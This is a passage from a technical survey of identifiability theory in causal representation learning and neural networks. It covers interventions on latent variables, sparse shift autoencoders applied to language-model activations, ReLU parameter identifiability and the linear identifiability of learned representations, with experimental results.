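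A hard intervention on z₂ can distinguish the two models. If it replaces z₂ with fresh noise of variance 1, the variances of x₁ and x₂ fall from 10 and 5 to 5 and 2, and their covariance falls from 7 to 3. Without an arrow, the intervention could only have changed the variance of z₂, so the covariance matrix would have changed by a multiple of a₂a₂ᵀ, and the product of the two variance changes would equal the square of the covariance change. Here the product is 15 and the square is 16, so the model without an arrow is wrong.

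A soft intervention that changes only the variance of e₂ would not have helped, because it changes the covariance matrix by a multiple of a₂a₂ᵀ whether or not the arrow exists. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, show more generally that if every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

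### The main identifiability theorems

Squires and colleagues study the case in which both the causal rules and the mixing function are linear. An observational dataset and one hard intervention on each latent are enough to identify the graph, the mixing matrix and which latent each intervention changed, up to the order and scale of the latents. The proof compares the inverse covariance matrices of the observational and interventional data. Intervening on a latent without parents changes this matrix by a rank-one matrix, while intervening on any other latent changes it by a rank-two matrix. The learner can therefore find the parentless latents first, remove their directions, and repeat the search among the rest.

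In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary. If even one latent is not intervened on, some models cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. With soft interventions that change more than the noise, the data identify only which latents are ancestors of which. For instance, they may show that z₁ influences z₃ through z₂, but not whether z₁ also influences z₃ directly. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result for hard interventions to data with more latents than observed variables. It uses higher-order cumulants, which add information beyond covariances only if the noise is not Gaussian.

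Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, make almost no assumptions about the distribution of the latents. They use its support, which is the set of values that can occur, and assume that the mixing function is a one-to-one polynomial. Their argument has two steps:

1. The learner trains an autoencoder whose decoder is a polynomial of the same degree as the true mixing function. If that degree is two, a learned coordinate ẑ cannot be quadratic in the true latents, because the decoder also uses ẑ², which would then have degree four. Every learned coordinate is therefore a linear combination of the true latents plus a constant.
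2. A do-intervention holds one latent zᵢ fixed while the others vary. The learner looks for a combination of coordinates that is constant throughout that dataset. Any combination that included another latent would vary, so this one must be zᵢ, up to shift and scale.

Interventions other than do-interventions give a weaker result. If they stop a latent's ancestors from limiting its range of values, the learner can separate groups of latents but may still mix the latents within a group.

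Ahuja and colleagues score recovery by pairing each learned coordinate with a true latent and averaging the correlations. On data generated by polynomial mixing functions, one do-intervention per latent gave scores of 95% to 100%. They also used images of two balls, where the latents are the balls' coordinates and the mixing function is a graphics program rather than a polynomial. On these images, one intervention per latent gave only 33% to 43%, while nine gave 81% to 88%. This agrees with their theory, which guarantees only approximate recovery for general smooth functions, and only with many do-interventions on each latent.

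Buchholz and colleagues allow any smooth one-to-one mixing function but assume that the latents are Gaussian and depend linearly on one another. Under these assumptions, one hard intervention per latent, with unknown targets, identifies the graph, as well as the latents up to order and scale. As in the proofs with auxiliary variables, subtracting log-densities between environments cancels the term that describes how the mixing function stretches space. This leaves a quadratic function of the latents, whose rank shows where the intervention fell in the graph. Their theorem excludes do-interventions, for which they have a counterexample. Fixing a latent at one value confines the data to a thin slice of the latent space, so the data provide little information about the mixing function elsewhere.

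In the simulations with ten latents and 100 observed variables, the learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true latents, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. For images of ten balls, which have 20 latents, the correlation was 0.89. The learned graphs had about 11 errors, compared with 37 for a graph with no arrows. But training often failed when the interventions changed only the variance of a latent and not its mean. The theorem still applies in that case, but the algorithm gets stuck because the training loss is hard to minimize.

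Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop all restrictions on the causal rules and the mixing function except smoothness and invertibility. For two latents, it is enough to have observational data, one hard intervention on each latent, and a condition that excludes coincidental matches between the original and new distributions. For more latents, they require two different hard interventions on each. When the learner divides the density of the data under one of these two interventions by the density under the other, everything cancels except the two distributions of the targeted latent. The ratio therefore depends on that latent alone, and a rival model can match it only with a coordinate that is a function of that latent.

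The latents are identified only up to their order and a separate invertible function of each. Because their scales are arbitrary, the model cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but it does determine how strongly one latent influences another under an information-theoretic measure. The learner must also know which two environments share a target, so the interventions are not entirely unknown. Ng and colleagues prove that for single-variable interventions, this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the numbering of the latents.

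| Theorem | Causal rules | Mixing function | Interventions | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One hard per latent | Order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per latent, not only in the noise | Only the ancestors of each latent are identified |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One do-intervention per latent | Order, shift and scale |
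| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Any smooth one-to-one function | One hard per latent, excluding do-interventions | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth invertible function | Two hard per latent, in known pairs | Order and a separate function of each latent |

*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) argues that the linear case is also useful for nonlinear data, because many methods, including some that train deep networks, recover the latents up to a linear map. A method for the linear case could then follow one of these in a longer pipeline, using interventions to resolve the remaining linear ambiguity.

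### Identification by a penalty on the causal graph

The theorems so far rely mostly on variation in the data to identify the latents. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, rely more on a penalty that the developer adds in training. They consider sequences of observations, such as video frames, in which the latents at each moment depend on earlier latents and on a recorded action. The model learns the latents and the causal graph together, and training penalizes every arrow in the graph.

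In their example, the latents are the positions of a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball. The tree's position depends only on its own past. The robot's depends on its own past, on the tree it may bump into and on the action. The ball's depends on its own past, the robot and the tree. These dependencies make seven arrows. Suppose all positions have Gaussian noise of the same size, and a rival model replaces the robot and ball positions with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The new coordinates still have independent noise, so the rival can fit the data perfectly. But each new coordinate depends on the past of both, on the tree and on the action, which brings the total to nine arrows. The penalty therefore favours the model with separate positions.

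The proof requires the past and the action to change the latents in enough different ways, which limits the ambiguity to a linear map. The penalty then reduces that map to reordering and rescaling if the true graph meets a connectivity condition. Even a sparse graph can fail this condition. For example, if two latents always influence each other and have the same other causes and effects, blending them adds no arrows, so the penalty cannot separate them. Lachapelle and colleagues implemented the penalty with learned on-off switches for the arrows and confirmed the predictions on synthetic data.

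### Fewer interventions and weaker assumptions

Intervening on each latent separately is impractical when there are hundreds of them. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that in the linear case, a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of the number of latents is enough if each intervention targets several latents. The targets can be unknown, but for every two latents, some environment must target the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse. Targeting each latent in a different set of five out of ten environments satisfies this condition, because two different sets of the same size each contain an environment that the other lacks. There are 252 such sets, so ten environments can cover 252 latents, while single-latent interventions would need 252.

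To achieve this reduction, Lee and colleagues assume that interventions set the targeted latents to a constant and that the observed data contain no measurement noise. They also need data from two noise conditions, and the ratio between a latent's noise variances in the two conditions must be different for every latent. These unequal ratios rule out rotations, as the clusters do in Kivva and colleagues' theorem.

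Lee and colleagues' main contribution is a guarantee for finite samples, whereas most earlier theorems assume unlimited data. They know of only one earlier error bound, from 2024. It covers single-variable interventions and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They prove that their own estimator recovers the graph, the mixing matrix and the intervention targets as the number of samples grows, without assuming a particular noise distribution.

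Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, also work with finite samples and allow noisy measurements. Their method pools information across environments to estimate the latents behind each observation. It was more accurate than the alternatives on synthetic data and on partly simulated data based on a network of signalling proteins. But the method assumes that the experimenter knows the graph and the targets, and that the mixing matrix has orthogonal columns.

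Ng and colleagues relax the assumptions about interventions instead. The interventions can be soft, affect several variables at once and have unknown targets, and the mixing function can be any that is smooth and one-to-one. If each latent equals a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, enough varied environments identify the whole graph. Each latent is identifiable only up to blending with its "surrounding parents", meaning parents that also directly cause all of its children. In the graph z₁ → z₂, the latent z₂ has no children, so z₁ counts as a surrounding parent and the learner may recover a blend of z₁ and z₂ instead of z₂.

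These conditions require many environments. Two latents joined by an arrow require eight. Ten latents that are all connected require at least 240, and these environments must change the latents' distributions in linearly independent ways.

Identifying the latents under the observed conditions does not guarantee correct predictions under new ones. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat identification and prediction under new conditions in a single framework, which covers nonlinear ICA, causal representation learning and models of drug or gene perturbations. Their central quantity is the difference in the latents' log-density between one condition and a reference condition. They prove that two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on a new one exactly when the equations linking these differences still hold there.

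Suppose the data cover untreated cells, cells given drug A and cells given drug B. Any two models that fit these data and assume that the drugs' effects on the log-density add up must agree about cells given both drugs. Without that assumption, two models can share the same latents and still disagree about the combination. To rely on an explanation in deployment, an auditor therefore needs both identifiability and an assumption about how new conditions relate to the tested ones.

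### Tests on more realistic data

Squires and colleagues applied their method to gene-activity measurements from 90,000 lung-cancer cells with different mutations of the KRAS gene. Nobody knows the true latents in these cells, so they could not check the result directly. They therefore fitted a model to ten of the mutations, set its small entries to zero, generated new data from it, and recovered the model from those data. This shows that the method works with realistic parameter values, but not that the mutations act as single-variable hard interventions, because the generated data satisfied that assumption by construction. The test also used between 1 million and 100 million samples, at least ten times the number of real cells.

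Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, identify six assumptions that the general nonlinear theorems need all at once:

- Each intervention targets a single latent.
- The interventions are hard.
- They come in matched pairs.
- The two distributions in a pair differ sufficiently.
- The samples are independent.
- The learner knows the number of latents.

A video of a moving robot violates several of these assumptions. For example, successive frames are not independent, and a motor command may move several joints without overriding the laws of motion.

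Acartürk and colleagues therefore aim to recover all the latents targeted by at least one intervention as a single block. If the block also contains all the parents of its members, and the interventions together change it in enough independent ways, the learner can separate the block from everything else. The learner may still blend latents within the block, such as the angles of a robot's shoulder and elbow. In a simulated task of estimating a robot's pose from images, the method kept significant information about the block even when the data violated further assumptions.

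### Sparse shift autoencoders for language models

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to language models, treating a model's activations as the observed data and concepts such as sentiment or topic as the latents. The method needs pairs of texts that differ in several concepts, but nobody has to label which ones. One pair in the paper is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of their five concepts. Such pairs are easy to obtain, since a developer can match sentences from Wikipedia or ask a language model to write them.

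The method starts from a finished language model and proceeds as follows:

1. Run both texts through the model and record the activations of the last token (the final word fragment) after the last layer.
2. Subtract one activation vector from the other to get the shift δ.
3. Train an encoder that maps δ to a short list of concept changes, and a decoder that reconstructs δ from the list. Both are linear maps plus a constant.
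4. Minimize the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero concept changes below a limit β.

Working with differences reduces the number of concepts the learner has to handle. The theory assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac. If a model represents more concepts than it has activations in a layer, as it may, nobody can recover c from z. But any concept that never changes within a pair drops out of the difference δ, so only the columns of A for the changing concepts matter. Those columns must be linearly independent, which limits the number of changing concepts to the number of activations in the layer, typically a few thousand.

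Without the sparsity limit, these assumptions identify the concept changes up to an invertible linear map, if the changes in the data span all the concepts. Such a map can still blend concepts, and the sparsity limit rules this out. Suppose there are two concepts, and a third of the pairs change only the first, a third only the second and a third both. The true changes then have (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 nonzero entries on average. If one coordinate tracks the sum of the two concepts and the other tracks the first concept, pairs that change only the first concept have two nonzero entries, and the average rises to 5/3. With β = 4/3, only the true concepts fit, up to order and scale. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for a single concept.

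The guarantee depends on which concepts change together. For each concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair that leaves the first fixed. This can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts. But if the two concepts in the example always changed together, every blend would also have two nonzero entries, and sparsity would not help separate them. For instance, if the texts always change both sentiment and topic, the method recovers coordinates that correspond to neither, as Joshi and colleagues note in *Position*.

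β has to equal the true average number of changes, which a developer doesn't know in practice. In the example, a limit of 5/3 would allow the blend, and a limit below 4/3 would prevent accurate reconstruction. Training also replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to minimize but depends on how the entries are scaled. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues found that recovery remained reasonably good when the autoencoder had more coordinates than there were changing concepts. In many of their tests on several language models, the method outperformed both ordinary sparse autoencoders and steering methods that require labelled concepts.

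### Whether pretraining data could supply the variation

Sparse shift autoencoders analyse a model after training. A developer who wants the model itself to have identifiable representations would need suitable variation in the pretraining data. Text from different websites, authors and periods might provide it if each source counts as an environment. The differences between sources are probably soft and affect many concepts at once, which is the setting that Ng and colleagues study. Under their conditions, 1,000 latents with no arrows between them would require at least 2,001 environments, and 1,000 latents that are all connected would require about 167 million. A large web crawl contains many thousands of sites, which may be enough if few latents influence one another, but probably not if most do.

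There are at least two other obstacles. The theorem assumes smooth densities over continuous data, but text is discrete. Ordinary pretraining also does not use the boundaries between sources as the theorem requires. The loss rewards accurate predictions of the next word fragment but does not require the model to explain every website with the same latents and mixing function, so the developer would have to add that constraint.

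Ahuja and colleagues note that their theorem also covers observational data filtered so that one latent has a fixed value, such as images with the same background colour. A developer could similarly select documents in a single language, without running any experiment. Filtering works only for properties that someone can already recognise, so it is better suited to identifying known concepts than to discovering unknown ones. The theorem also assumes a polynomial mixing function and continuous latents, which are hard to justify for text.

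A developer could instead add rewritten texts to the pretraining data, for example by changing the sentiment of a review while keeping its topic. If the rewriting also made the reviews shorter, sentiment and length would change together, and the new pairs would not separate them. Rewritten texts may still be more useful during pretraining than afterwards, because a model trained only on texts where sentiment and topic change together may represent both with a single direction. The columns of A for the two concepts would then be parallel, and the developer could not separate the concepts using any paired texts collected later.

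## What a model's outputs fix about its weights and representations

The theorems on latent variables and causes are about whether training recovers the variables behind the data, and nobody can check their assumptions for a large web crawl. A more modest question, which needs fewer assumptions, is how similar two trained models must be inside if they give the same outputs. If they must be similar, retraining will give a repeatable result, whether or not it matches the true latents.

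### Weights

Reordering the hidden units of a layer leaves a network's function unchanged. If the units are ReLUs, so does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds) by any positive λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ, because max(0, λa) = λ·max(0, a). For example, 3·max(0, 2x + 1) and 1.5·max(0, 4x + 2) are the same function. If the units apply the S-shaped function tanh, flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a).

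In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that the function computed by a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units determines its weights, up to reordering the units and flipping signs. Charles Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which the same holds for deeper tanh networks. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that for ReLU networks, how far the function determines the weights depends on the architecture and on the function's geometry.

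That geometry consists of flat pieces joined along creases. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit creates a straight crease where the sum it computes crosses zero. The position of the crease gives the unit's incoming weights and bias up to scale, and the change in slope across it gives the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming weight vector. In a network with a second hidden layer, the crease from a second-layer unit bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, because the first-layer unit switches on or off there. The bends show which unit comes earlier. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used these creases to reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs.

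Also in 2020, Phuong and Lampert showed that, for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, there is an open set of weights (one that contains every sufficiently small change to its members) that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling, provided that both networks being compared avoid certain exceptional weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) removed that condition and extended the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. The functions such an architecture can compute therefore vary in as many independent directions as it has parameters, minus one for each hidden unit. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases, so its functions vary in 10 independent directions. "Most" in the title refers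 to architectures, and the theorem does not show that training usually ends in the identifiable region.

A network's outputs may not fix its weights if it has more units than it needs. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the outputs. If a network contains two copies of a unit, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the outputs. In the XOR network from earlier, h₂ has an outgoing weight of −2, so two copies with outgoing weights of −1 and −1, or −3 and 1, could replace it. Redundant units also produced many of the rival circuits in small networks.

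Removing every redundant unit from a ReLU network still does not guarantee unique weights. For example, a chain of two units that computes max(0, max(0, x + b₁) + b₂), where b₂ is negative, equals max(0, x + b₁ + b₂). The chain needs both units, but the biases (3, −1) and (4, −2) give the same function. This happens because the second unit outputs zero around the point where the first one switches on, so the first unit's crease does not appear in the output. If the chain instead computes max(0, b₂ − max(0, x + b₁)) with a positive b₂, the output has creases at −b₁ and b₂ − b₁, and their positions determine both biases. Grillo and Montúfar prove that wider networks can also have open sets of weights that are not identifiable even though no unit can be removed.

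The reconstruction results usually assume that the analyst knows the function for every real-valued input. Training data cover far fewer inputs, and the XOR task has only four. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on a smaller set of inputs is enough. But a language model receives only sequences from a finite vocabulary and probably has many surplus units, so its outputs on text are unlikely to determine its weights.

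### Representations in the final layer

Two models with different weights can still have equivalent representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this holds in the final layer, up to a linear map, for a family of models that includes image classifiers and GPT-style language models. Let f(x) be the representation of a text x just before the model's last linear layer, with M activations. Let g(y) be the vector of weights that the last layer uses to score the token y. The model's probability for y as the next token is

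p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a reference token y₀. Dividing the probability of y by that of y₀ cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x).
2. Suppose another model, with functions f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Its log-ratios are also the same, so (g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))ᵀf′(x).
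3. Choose M tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and likewise for g′. Put these vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so a single linear map converts one model's representation of every text into the other's. For example, suppose M = 2 and the log-ratios of two tokens to the reference token are 3 and 1 for some text. A model with difference vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) must represent that text as (3, 1), and a model with difference vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1) must represent it as (1.5, −0.5). For any text, if the second model's representation is (a, b), the first model's is (2a, a + b).

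The third step requires the diversity condition, which can hold only if the model has at least M + 1 possible outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 activations in its final layer. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 activations in its final layer does not.

A linear map preserves what linear classifiers can extract from the layer, but it can mix hundreds of units, so labels on individual units do not apply after the mapping.

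Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained models match the theorem. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear maps that make two representations as similar as possible. The average correlation is 1 if one representation is a linear map of the other. For models that learned to match patches of small images, the correlation rose during training and was higher with more data and more hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the final layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. The theorem does not cover the GPT-2 comparison, because the four models have final layers of different sizes and do not give identical probabilities.

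### Models of different sizes and "all or none"

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle et al., 2025) extends the result to models with different numbers of activations and drops the diversity condition. Suppose a model has three activations in its final layer, and the third entry of g(y) is the same for every token. That entry cancels in g(y) − g(y₀), so the third activation has no effect on the probabilities and can depend on the text in any way. The outputs can identify only the part of the representation that the last layer uses to distinguish tokens.

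Marconato and colleagues define a model's effective complexity as the dimension of the part of its representations that affects its outputs. Two models with the same next-token probabilities must have the same effective complexity, even if one has 768 activations and the other has 1,600. An invertible linear map relates the parts that affect the outputs, while the remaining parts can differ arbitrarily.

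This result helps explain why researchers keep finding linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the representations of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". A flat boundary may also separate English texts from texts in other languages. Invertible linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel and flat boundaries flat. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with a given next-token distribution have such a property or none do. The conditions matter because the part of the representation that does not affect the outputs can break the pattern. In the model with three activations, the third could make two differences stop being parallel without changing any probability.

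An auditor who finds a linear direction for a concept may have learned mainly about the model's predictions, because any other model with the same predictions would also have that direction, no matter how it computes them.

The shared representation may also differ from the true latents. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates two learned representations only to each other. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) try to relate a language model's representation to the true latents. They assume that discrete concepts generate both the context and the next token, and that the text nearly determines the concepts. Under further conditions, the final-layer representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts, given the context.

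That is weaker than recovering the concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, while a final layer typically has a few thousand activations, and a linear map from a million numbers to a few thousand can't be undone without further assumptions. The approximate version of the theorem also assumes that the tokens compared in the proof carry nearly the same information about the concepts, which is awkward for a theory of how predicting tokens reveals concepts.

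### When outputs are only nearly equal

Two training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can have very different representations even when their outputs differ very little. It measures the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over labels y sampled from the first model, p.

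Nielsen and colleagues construct a model that places the vectors g(y) for several labels around a circle, all with length ρ, and gives each input a representation that points mostly towards its correct label. A second model has the same arrangement with the labels shuffled. As ρ grows, both models become nearly certain of the correct label, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. But the labels remain in different places, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When the researchers raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the models' representations never exceeded 0.001.

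The proof of linear identifiability relies on the log-ratios of many labels, including very unlikely ones, but the KL divergence gives those labels almost no weight. Suppose one model gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.9999 for "cat", 0.00009 for "dog" and 0.00001 for "ship", and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, but the log-ratio of "dog" to "ship" is 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other, so the models place the picture differently relative to those two labels. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, is also insensitive to such differences. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on a dataset with one label per input and still have representations that no linear map relates.

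A similar effect appeared in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in the other. The average canonical correlation was 0.55. This shows that equal loss does not imply equal representations, but it is not a clean example of the theorem, because the two models had a large KL divergence of about 1.1. The classifiers also had only two activations in their final layer. Ten clusters cannot all be neighbours in two dimensions, so some must be separated, which might not be necessary in a layer with thousands of activations.

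Patrik Reizinger and others made the objection more broadly in a 2024 position paper. According to Nelson and colleagues, the paper shows that a small KL divergence also fails to determine other properties of language models that researchers care about. One reason is that the loss averages over the text in the data, so two models can have the same loss and still respond differently to a kind of prompt that never occurs there.

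Nielsen and colleagues define a different distance between models so that closeness in outputs implies similar representations. This distance gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. For each label y, they divide log p(y | x) by the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-ratio between y and the reference label. They measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs, and take the largest result over the labels. The full distance also includes a matching term in which inputs and labels swap roles, and two terms with very small weights. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the final-layer representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1.

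This guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). For the CIFAR-10 models, with M = 2, the limit is 0.25, and the measured distance was about 1.55. For a language model with 4,096 activations in its final layer, the limit would be about 0.00012. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that a tighter bound exists, because the dissimilarity they observed grew more slowly than the bound.

In practice, wider networks seem to learn more similar representations. On a simple classification task, they trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. The wider networks were closer under the new distance and had more similar representations, which agrees with Roeder and colleagues' results for images. But wider layers also multiplied the number of circuits in the logic-gate networks of Méloux and colleagues. Width may therefore make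 representations more repeatable across training runs while increasing the number of possible explanations for any one network.

### Intermediate layers

Interpretability researchers often study middle layers, whose outputs are transformed nonlinearly by later layers. The log-ratio argument does not cover these middle layers, but Nelson and colleagues extend it to them by limiting how much the later layers can distort distances.

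Let f map the input to the layer of interest, and let g be the rest of the network, so the output is g(f(x)). If another trained model, with corresponding parts f′ and g′, gives the same outputs, then g∘f = g′∘f′. If the later layers lose no information, g′ has an inverse on its outputs, and f′ = T∘f with T = g′⁻¹∘g. With no restriction on the later layers, T could be any smooth invertible map, since g′ could undo T and then apply g.

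The restriction is that g must be locally bi-Lipschitz, which means that for nearby representations z and z′,

‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖.

With L = 0.1, for example, the later layers can neither stretch nor shrink short distances by more than a factor of 1.1. If L = 0 for both models, T preserves distances exactly. By a classical theorem, it is then a rigid motion, made up of rotations, reflections and shifts. If L is small but positive, T can change distances by a factor of up to (1 + L)². When the representations fill a region of diameter Δ, no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. A result from geometry then guarantees a rigid motion that differs from T by at most

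ε = c√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c depends only on the number of activations in the layer.

This condition rules out warps that defeated earlier methods. For example, Locatello and colleagues' proof allows a warp of the uniform square that moves the point (0.9, 0.5) from 0.4 to about 0.45 from the centre, a stretch of 12%. If both models have L = 0.05, T can stretch distances by at most 1.05² − 1, or about 10%, so the models cannot differ by this warp.

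However, the theorem gives a very weak numerical guarantee. Nelson and colleagues calculate that c is about 18.8 for a layer with three activations, and c increases with the number of activations. With c = 18.8, the permitted error ε reaches the full diameter Δ once L is about 0.0014, so the bound rules nothing out if later layers stretch distances by more than about 0.14%. The formula is useful mainly for predicting which changes in training should make representations more repeatable.

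Some of the other assumptions fit autoencoders better than classifiers or language models. The later layers of an image classifier discard most of what distinguishes one cat from another, so they have no inverse. The theorem also requires the set of representations to be convex, which rules out gaps, but a classifier's representations tend to form separate clusters.

In applying the theorem to language models, Nelson and colleagues treat the final-layer representation as the output that both models share, but Roeder and colleagues' theorem fixes that representation only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances. The conclusion about rigid motions therefore seems to need an extra assumption, either that this linear map is close to a rotation or that the last linear layer is one of the layers that must preserve distances.

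A rigid motion can still include a rotation, which mixes the coordinates. Nelson and colleagues remove the rotation by rescaling the representation and applying independent component analysis (ICA). If ICA has a clearly best answer, the coordinates from two training runs agree up to order and sign, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ do not depend on ε. This result does not require the coordinates to be independent.

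Concluding that the coordinates are the true latents requires assuming that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, that the data-generating process also nearly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs its inputs perfectly. The position of a fixed-size white square on a black background meets the distance condition, because moving the square a little changes the same number of pixels wherever it is. If the size also varies, moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. When the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, the process is bi-Lipschitz with a factor of 2, which corresponds to L = 1, far beyond the range where the bound is informative.

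### Experiments on autoencoders and pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues first tested whether a training choice that lowers L makes retraining more repeatable. They trained pairs of autoencoders that compressed each handwritten digit in MNIST to two activations. Every linear layer was orthogonal, so it preserved distances as far as its shape allowed. The nonlinear function multiplied negative inputs by a leak α between 0 and 1. With three such layers in the decoder, the distortion factor is at most 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5 and about 1.4 for α = 0.9.

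As the measured distortion fell, the two models in a pair agreed more closely after the best rigid alignment, and the error followed the shape of the formula reasonably well. The same pattern appeared in 180 runs on single digits. Part of this result is expected, because at α = 1 the network is linear and training amounts to finding the best-fitting plane through the data, which is usually unique up to a rotation. The main plot uses the average distortion over sampled points, whereas the theorem requires the maximum, but the appendix reports a similar pattern for the maximum.

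The experiment also found a capability cost: reconstruction improved as the distortion grew. The most repeatable autoencoders were therefore not the most accurate.

The next test used pairs of existing models, including Pythia-160M (a small language model), ResNet-18 (an image classifier) and a masked autoencoder (which learns to fill in hidden parts of images). For each pair, Nelson and colleagues looked for the best transformation from one model's representation to the other's, then divided the average remaining error by the largest distance between any two representations.

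| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips only | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA, then reordering and sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA reduced the error in every pair without information about which representations should match. It achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement that the best rigid map gave over simple reordering. Individual coordinates still differed noticeably between runs.

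Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but their numbers don't support this. Pythia's error of 0.131 is about three times that of the masked autoencoders. The error is measured relative to the largest distance between representations, so it is more than 13% of the typical distance, which is smaller. For Pythia and ResNet-18, the experiment covered only the layer just before the output, so the new theorem about intermediate layers remains untested on language models.

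### Recovering known and unknown variables

Nelson and colleagues tested whether the coordinates match the true latents, using four image datasets with known latents, such as an object's position and colour. They trained ordinary autoencoders, varied only the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and then applied ICA. Their main measure, modularity, is high when each coordinate represents only one latent. ICA raised average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three methods designed for this purpose reached 0.59.

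The gain varied widely between datasets. Modularity roughly doubled on simple rendered shapes, but rose only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot. Methods that restrict the latents to discrete values scored even higher, with 0.95 on the rendered shapes. The experimenters also used the true latents to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the latents are unknown.

The largest test used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes the cells, but images also vary with the microscope, the laboratory and the plate that holds the cells. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to OpenPhenom's representations, trained decision trees to distinguish altered cells from unaltered ones, and tested the trees on other plates. The score is the probability that the trees rank a random altered example above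 a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Gene | Original representation | Rescaled | Rescaled, random rotation | Rescaled, ICA rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
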